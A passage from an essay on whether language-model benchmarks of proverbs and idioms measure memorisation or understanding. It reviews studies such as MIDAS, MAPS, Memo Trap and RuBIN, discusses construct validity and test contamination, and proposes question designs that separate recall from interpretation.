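| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 45.5% |

These results are relevant to proverbs because solving a mathematics problem doesn't require understanding figurative language or local culture. If models pick a wrong number on problems they can solve, some of the drop on ProverbIT probably comes from a general tendency to choose an option even when all of them are wrong. An approximate answer is also much harder to justify in mathematics than a synonym is in a proverb.

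Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2% when the instructions mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect. ProverbIT offers "none" as an option but doesn't warn the model that the real ending may be missing, so a one-sentence warning might raise scores on the benchmark considerably.

### Idioms a model can't finish

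Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, asked models directly what idioms mean and compared the results for idioms a model could complete with those for idioms it couldn't. They used MIDAS, a collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They count proverbs and slang as idioms.

Each question gives an idiom and five possible meanings. The four wrong ones are real meanings of other idioms. Two resemble the words of the idiom in the question, and two resemble its true meaning. The model answers each question three times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and gets credit only if it is right all three times. A model that always chose the same letter would score zero, and independent guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

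To find out which idioms a model had memorised, the researchers removed the last word and asked for it, after excluding unsuitable idioms much as the 2022 study of GPT-2 had done. These are GPT-4o's scores on the questions about meaning:

| Language | Memorised idioms | Other idioms | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4% | 90.4% | 6.0 |
| German | 92.2% | 85.6% | 6.6 |
| Chinese | 93.4% | 80.0% | 13.4 |
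| Korean | 83.3% | 72.9% | 10.4 |
| Arabic | 81.0% | 73.9% | 7.1 |
| Turkish | 85.9% | 72.4% | 13.5 |

All four models tested scored higher on memorised idioms than on other idioms in every language. GPT-4o made nearly three times as many mistakes on the other English idioms as on the memorised ones, and about twice as many in Turkish. Still, it usually found the right meaning of idioms it couldn't finish.

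The model may not have worked out these meanings by itself, because it could have read an explanation of an idiom and still fail to supply the last word. The test for memorisation gives only the beginning of the idiom, while the question about meaning gives all of it, which is a much better reminder. People also understand some sayings at once that they couldn't have finished. A model may also have read the idiom with a different last word, or read its definition often enough to retain the sense but not the wording.

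A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose GPT-4o gets 96% of English idioms right if it has read an explanation and 60% if it hasn't. If it has read explanations of a share *f* of the "unmemorised" idioms, its score on them will be

0.96 × *f* + 0.60 × (1 − *f*)

This equals 90% when *f* is about 83%. The 60% is invented, but the example shows that a model could score 90% on unmemorised idioms and still score much lower on idioms whose meaning is new to it.

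The memorisation test was also easier for some models than for others. For Aya Expanse 32B and the other model they ran on their own computers, Kim and colleagues counted an idiom as memorised if the start of the right word was among the model's five most likely continuations. GPT-4o had to produce the word in at least one of five attempts, at a setting that makes the attempts nearly identical. This gave Aya a big advantage, so its higher memorisation rate in English (80%, compared with GPT-4o's 67%) is weak evidence that it remembers more idioms.

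Two results are better signs that models infer some meanings. GPT-4o rated how easily one could work out each idiom's meaning from its words, on a scale from 1 to 5. The English idioms it got right averaged 2.69 and those it got wrong 2.09. However, an idiom may seem transparent just because its meaning is familiar, which makes the ratings less reliable. Adding an example sentence to the question also helped, especially in Korean and Turkish. An example can narrow down the possible meanings even if the model never read a definition of the idiom.

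Memory seems to matter more when we compare whole models instead of individual expressions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each riddle's text and asked them to continue it word for word. Models that reproduced more riddles nearly verbatim also tended to solve more, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models partly retrieved the answers from memory. This is plausible, but larger models tend to be better at both remembering and reasoning, so we would expect such a correlation even if they solved every riddle by reasoning.

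### Proverbs in conversation and the question turned round

The MIDAS researchers took the last-word test partly from MAPS, an earlier collection of 2,313 proverbs and sayings in six languages. For MAPS, Liu, Koto and colleagues (*Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?*, 2023) put each proverb into a short conversation and asked language models to choose between two answers about what the speaker meant. In an Indonesian example, someone whose boss has punished them despite an explanation says "the rice has become porridge". The right answer is that nothing can now change the boss's reaction.

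Models that completed more proverbs were not consistently better at interpreting them. For individual proverbs, memorisation clearly helped models with interpretation in English, but the results in Chinese were mixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may rely on the conversation when there is one. They also assume that a model that remembers a proverb's wording has probably read about its meaning, because proverbs rarely appear online without being used or explained. This assumption is reasonable for "no pain, no gain", which has its own page on Wiktionary, but less so for a proverb that appears only in bare lists.

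They then asked what the speaker does *not* mean. Each question has two options, so anyone who can answer the original can answer this one by choosing the other option. A model that gets a share *p* of the original questions right but overlooks the "not" would score 1 − *p*, so 85% would become 15%. Nearly all the models that had done well now did badly, and the larger ones often did worse than the smaller ones. Only mT0, which had extra training on following instructions, still did well.

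We can learn little about proverbs from this failure, because the conversation and the two interpretations were the same as before. A model that had chosen the right interpretation now only needed to reject it. The models, which included Llama 2, are now very old, but the result is a useful warning for ProverbIT, because a question that requires rejecting something can lower a score sharply even when a model's knowledge of the proverb hasn't changed.

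### When the words mean just what they say

Knowing an idiom can also mislead a model when the phrase is meant literally, as when a farmer slips in the barn, kicks the bucket and spills the milk. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell the two senses apart in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. Their collection, which appeared in June, has 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Most idioms appear in both senses, with a sentence and a short dialogue for each. The model chooses among the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers.

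| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian | 97% | 35% | 99% | 40% |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic | 97% | 77% | 99% | 72% |
| 12 languages and dialects with less text online | 87% | 59% | 95% | 53% |

These models gave the figurative meaning of Chinese, Japanese and Russian idioms in many places where the context ruled it out. A test with only figurative uses would miss these errors and suggest that the models have almost mastered the idioms. When Almheiri and colleagues gave no context, Gemini chose the figurative meaning more often than the literal one by 79 percentage points. That is a sensible default for an isolated idiom, but models often keep to it when the context requires the literal meaning.

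Two further tests were meant to separate memory from reasoning. In the first, models had to give the figurative meaning without any context, and GPT-5.2 scored 84% on the 12 languages with less text online. In the second, which added the context and an English definition, it scored 96%. This test, which the researchers call reasoning, mostly measures whether a model understands the other language well enough to recognise a translation, because the model can simply pick the option that matches the definition.

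Native speakers of nine of the languages answered a sample of the main questions and averaged 94%. The best commercial model for each language averaged 81%, a figure that favors the models because the best one was chosen separately for each language. The gap was widest in Russian, where people scored 99% and the best commercial model 65%.

Some of the literal questions were faulty. The researchers wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, so the literal option doesn't always suit the sentence, especially in Japanese. Human scores were lowest in Japanese, at 88%. The faulty questions may account for some of the models' errors in Japanese, but they can't explain the Russian result, since Russian speakers had almost no trouble with the same questions.

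### When the saying has to end differently

In *Memo Trap*, a task from a 2022–23 contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, the model has to depart from a saying on purpose. The contest offered prizes for tasks that larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, give this example, in which the model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder":

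> Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow

The instruction contains the answer, so a person could easily answer correctly without having heard the saying or understanding it. People who checked a sample of the 936 items agreed with every answer, but in most model families, larger models did steadily worse. GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models are more strongly influenced by what they learned in pretraining when the instructions conflict with it.

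They also point out that a model starting with "fonder" could still go on to end the quote with "heavy", for instance with "fonder and the suitcase heavy". A full stop after each option would rule this out.

The trend did not hold for every task in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 winning tasks improved again in even larger models. A single worked example in the instructions stopped the decline on all of them. However, the largest model in Google's PaLM family improved only slightly on Memo Trap and stayed below chance.

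Reasoning models later gave mixed results. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varied how long three models reasoned before answering. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini became more accurate with longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell when it began to reason at length, then roughly levelled off as its reasoning grew longer. On ProverbIT, extended reasoning had raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 27 points. Both tasks require a model to resist a familiar pattern, but their results differ, which is a reason not to treat either as a general measure of that ability.

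Altered sayings can also test meaning, if the change affects the lesson. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) includes Persian sayings with one changed word, such as "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", where the original has the moon. Others keep the structure but reverse the meaning, such as "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy", where the original prefers the wise enemy. A model can spot both changes by comparing the words with the original. But the reversed saying also gives odd advice, which a model might notice even if it had never read the original.

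## What can be inferred from a score, and which test designs allow more?

A model that completes 90% of a set of Russian proverbs has learned most of their endings. We would need more evidence to claim that it understands the proverbs or Russian culture. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its builders say it measures, so a score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

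Benchmark builders often don't establish what can be inferred from a score. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

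Bean and colleagues advise test builders to first define the ability they want to measure, including what doesn't count as having it. This advice would have helped the Gamayun team, whose RuBIN questions mostly ask how a phrase ends. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* draws a conclusion from them about "culturally grounded reasoning", but completing a phrase takes hardly any reasoning, so that conclusion needs a different test.

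Scores on other tests can help show what a benchmark measures. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on completing proverbs followed their scores on film trivia more closely than their scores on applying proverbs, the completion test would mainly measure memory for text. Larger models tend to do better at everything, though, so evaluators would have to compare models of similar size.

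### Exposure as the thing to measure

People learn sayings by hearing them, so it may seem unfair to object when a model learns them by reading. *Neural correlates of Korean proverb processing* cites a "language experience" hypothesis that people come to understand figurative expressions through meaningful exposure to them. Research on Alzheimer's disease also suggests that people often explain proverbs from memory. *The importance of being apt* (Roncero and de Almeida, 2014) reviews one study in which patients with impaired abstract thinking still interpreted proverbs accurately. A later study found this only for familiar proverbs.

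Gamayun's team wanted to know what its model had learned from Russian web pages. A team with that aim needs to measure exposure, and a correct ending is direct evidence of it.

This is a good defence of completion tests if nobody claims more for them. But the hypothesis is about *meaningful* exposure. A person usually hears a proverb from someone who is applying it to a situation, while a model may have read it only in an alphabetical list. A correct ending is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

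### Recall as necessary but not sufficient

Another view is that a model has to know a saying, but a test should also show what the model can do with it. *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, a study of idiom knowledge at different ages, points out that people can't use an idiom without knowing its form, but they can sometimes understand it. Children work out some idioms from the context or from the words, and generally understand idioms before they produce them. GPT-4o likewise identified the right meaning of most idioms it couldn't finish. A low completion score therefore shows that a model can't quote the sayings, but it is weak evidence that the model would misunderstand a user who quoted them.

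In the Alzheimer's studies, patients who explained familiar proverbs well had trouble with unfamiliar ones, probably because they could retrieve a stored meaning but could no longer work out a new one. A test of only familiar proverbs would have missed this problem.

*CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test about regional cooking, distinguishes having cultural knowledge from applying it, and Chafik and colleagues score explaining, sorting and matching proverbs separately. But a task about applying a proverb also tests whether the model can follow a story and the instructions. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these other abilities separately, so that a model doesn't lose credit for knowing a proverb because it reads the language poorly.

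### Culture as more than a list

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, see culture as something people make and contest as they talk, and object to treating it as a stock of facts. In one of their examples, two Latina students from rival gangs confront each other. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia replies in English that Lupe's Spanish "ain't all that". Understanding the exchange requires seeing that Lupe is asserting a Mexican identity and Patricia is disputing it. People can use proverbs in the same way, for instance to sound wise or to mock a grandparent, but asking a model for a proverb's last word doesn't test whether it understands these uses.

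Zhou and colleagues also argue that systems which collect cultural "facts" from the web mostly learn stereotypes. For example, Midwesterners call fizzy drinks "pop", and other Americans associate the word with them. The association is a separate fact from the habit, and such associations can outlast the habits they came from. Web text also leaves out whatever people never think to discuss. RuBIN's sources include meme encyclopedias, which are similarly biased towards what someone found worth explaining.

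*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) analyses 20 cultural benchmarks and identifies six common design choices that oversimplify culture. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that many tasks that don't look cultural also depend on culture. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior at work often opens with a remark about the season or the weather.

The stereotype objection is weaker for phrase completion than for most cultural benchmarks, because asking how a proverb ends doesn't require any claim about what Russians believe. A survey can also show that Russians know the proverb. The objection that culture is an activity is harder to answer. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) uses Indonesian questions that require linking several facts, but they still don't test what people do with those facts.

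Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, localisation, which means adapting an application to a particular group of users. A program that translates Soviet comedies needs to recognise famous film lines, while a medical chatbot may need to recognise very few. Once the builders have named the application and its users, a list of lines can be a good test of one thing the application needs.

### What secrecy can and cannot prevent

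A leaked answer key spoils a test on any of these views. A model trained on a file that pairs a RuBIN question with the letter Г could answer correctly without having learned the phrase. That is contamination, whereas exposure means only that the saying or its explanation appeared elsewhere in its training data, for instance in novels or dictionaries. Bean and colleagues address the two separately in their checklist, which recommends holding back some questions to guard against leaks and checking whether a benchmark's source material appears in common training corpora.

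Keeping a test private, as the AI Alliance does with RuBIN, helps only with leaks, and it matters which part of the test is secret. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of MERA with images, audio and video. Developers download its code and questions, run their models and upload the answers, while the organisers keep the answer keys for the private tests. Hiding the key protects a hard physics problem, but it would do almost nothing for the proverb about the fish and the pond, since almost any Russian could supply the ending.

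Chervyakov and colleagues also watermark images and video frames with an overlay, and audio with an inaudible signal. The watermarks changed models' scores by less than 5%, and usually by less than 1%. Anyone who finds a marked file in a training corpus can tell where it came from, but outsiders rarely see the corpus, and the mark doesn't prevent a developer from training on the file. A six-word proverb is also too short to hold a hidden mark. Builders of text benchmarks can add a "canary", a unique string of characters, to their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but the canary is lost if someone copies only the questions.

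A third measure looks for signs that a model was trained on the test data. The team simulates such a leak by fine-tuning a copy of a model on the test data, then trains a detector to tell the copy from the unmodified model. The detector compares how well each predicts the original items and slightly altered ones, with words missing, doubled or swapped. Given one leaked and one clean example, such a detector ranks them correctly about 89% of the time for images, 88% for video and 81% for audio.

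Comparing how well a model predicts the original and altered wording of a test item would be a less reliable way to detect whether it has seen the test when the items are proverbs. A model that has read a proverb thousands of times will predict the original much better than an altered version, even if it has never seen the test. The comparison would have to focus on the wording of the question and the wrong options, which only the test contains.

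Publishing only part of a test can also reveal contamination. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that people find easy, 112 of them public and 432 private. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination would be a likely reason. A test builder could do the same with proverbs, provided that the public and private ones were equally well known. But the comparison would not detect exposure to the proverbs themselves, which would raise both scores.

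### Five kinds of question about one proverb

An evaluator can ask several kinds of question about the same proverb to test whether a model understands it or has only encountered it in training. One example is "Too many cooks spoil the broth", which means that too many people working on one thing can ruin it.

- **Completion.** The model gets "Too many cooks..." and supplies the rest.
- **Meaning.** It reads the whole proverb and picks the right lesson from four, none of which repeats any of the proverb's main words.
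- **Use.** It decides whether the proverb fits a new situation. It fits six managers who rewrite an advert until nobody can tell what it is selling. It doesn't fit six neighbours who each clear part of a path and finish before lunch, or a hotel that dismisses a cook for oversalting the broth.
- **Altered ending.** It reads "Too many cooks improve the broth" and picks a situation that suits the new version, such as six readers who each catch a different mistake in a book.
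- **Invented proverb.** It answers the questions on meaning and use for "Five hands on the string bring down the kite", which was made up for this purpose and has the same lesson.

The table shows what to expect from a model that has memorised only the wording, from one that has also memorised an explanation, and from one that understands the proverb:

| Question | Wording memorised | Wording and explanation memorised | Proverb understood |
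|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Right | Right | Right only if the model also knows the wording |
| Meaning | Near chance | Right | Right |
| Use | Misled by shared words such as "cook" | Right if the situation resembles a published example | Right for both apt and inapt uses |
| Altered ending | Gives the usual lesson | Gives the usual lesson | Gives the new lesson |
| Invented proverb | Near chance | Near chance | Nearly as good as with the real proverb |

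Evaluators should report the five scores separately, because an average would hide the pattern across them. A model that has memorised an explanation could do well on completion and meaning, and on some questions about use, without understanding anything.

Each question about use should pair a story that fits the proverb with one that doesn't, and a model should get credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that says the proverb always fits would then score zero, and one that guesses at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right. The stories should share few words with the proverb, except where a shared word is meant to mislead the model. For *ePiC*, Ghosh and Srivastava (2021) collected stories of this kind from crowdworkers and found that the models of the time did much worse than people. Those stories have been public for five years, so a new test would need new ones.

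The question about the altered ending concerns its lesson, because a model could detect the change just by comparing words, as it can in ProverbIT. Current models still sometimes miss such changes. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. The test needs a human baseline too. *Old Proverbs in New Skins*, a brain-imaging study that used familiar, unfamiliar and altered German proverbs, shows that the same comparison is possible with human readers.

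Invented proverbs are the most useful control, because no model can have read an explanation of them. A model could connect the invented proverb about kites to the one about cooks only by recognizing that both illustrate the same lesson, which already takes understanding. A more serious problem is that invented proverbs tend to use obvious images, while many real proverbs are obscure. The Korean study sorted 200 real proverbs into transparent and opaque, and evaluators could have people rate real and invented proverbs in the same way.

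If real and invented proverbs are equally transparent, the difference between a model's scores on them estimates how much exposure helps. Suppose a model correctly judges the use of 92% of real proverbs and 60% of invented ones. Exposure would then add about 32 points. If the scores were 92% and 88%, it would add about four, but with 100 proverbs of each kind the standard error of the difference is also about four points. A real test would need hundreds of proverbs.

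The test format can also affect the results. The Alzheimer's patients lost their advantage on familiar proverbs when they had to choose among four answers, including literal ones. Evaluators should therefore let models explain some of the proverbs freely. When a model fails, they can repeat the question with a note on the meaning, as in the meme tests.

### Matching proverbs by frequency

Evaluators can also compare real proverbs that occur equally often in training text, some with explanations and others only in lists. If a model interprets the explained proverbs better, the explanations probably helped. But few developers let outsiders search their training data, and the frequency studies show that simple counts can be misleading.

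People's ratings of how well they know an expression are a poor substitute for a count of how often it appeared in a model's training data. *The Elephant in the Room*, a review of research on figurative language, distinguishes familiarity, which is one person's experience of an expression, from conventionality, which is how established it is in the community. A survey of Russians measures how well Russians know a proverb, but the proverb may have appeared far more or far less often in a particular model's training data than the survey suggests.

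A model's ability to complete a proverb is a more direct sign that it is familiar with it, and MIDAS divided its idioms on this basis. In *Irony and Proverb Comprehension in Schizophrenia*, the patients' difficulty was more pronounced when the analysis included only proverbs they said they knew. Ignoring familiarity can therefore hide a weakness in understanding as well as exaggerate one. But scoring each model only on proverbs it can complete gives each model a different set, and a weak model may be left with only the easiest.

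### Using new material

A model cannot simply recall an explanation of a new riddle, an invented proverb or a meme that appeared after its cut-off date. However, these items test less cultural knowledge. Nobody grew up with an invented proverb, so a good score on it shows that a model can interpret figurative language, but not that it knows anything Russians share. New memes do test some shared culture, although they are more familiar to young people and heavy internet users.

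Evaluators have to keep writing and checking new test items as later models train on the earlier ones, so it seems best to use new items as a small control alongside familiar sayings.

### Requiring the same answer across variants

A single correct answer may be luck, or may depend on how the question happens to be worded. Kelly and colleagues therefore wrote their questions in families of four, with different names, details or layouts but the same task, and gave each model six attempts at every question. If *c*₁ to *c*₄ are the numbers of correct attempts at the four questions, the family's score is

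*F* = ∏ⱼ C(*c*ⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts out of *c*. This is the probability that four attempts at each question, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. It is a severe standard. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts gets 5/15, or a third, for that family.

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
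| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If every attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 had an independent 91.2% chance of success, it would get all 16 right only 23% of the time. It actually did so 63.0% of the time, so its failures were concentrated on particular questions. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had failures on only one of the four questions. If a model misjudges a proverb in only one of four situations, evaluators should examine that situation before concluding that the model doesn't understand the proverb.

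Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so these results are mostly not about language. The method would carry over to proverbs, but it would need a lot of checking. After an audit, the team discarded 115 of the 251 families whose original question people found easy, because of ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or variants that had changed the task. Refusals also count as failures. They lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points, and could lower it much more on a test that used song lyrics.

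There is also no human baseline for whole families, because people answered only the original questions, once each. They were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get four such questions all right about 68% of the time. An evaluator who demands consistency from a model should therefore measure it in people as well.

Consistent answers don't rule out memory either. A model that has memorised the explanation of "Too many cooks spoil the broth" can repeat it however the question is worded. To rule out memory, the variants have to change the situation, so that the proverb fits some of them and not others.
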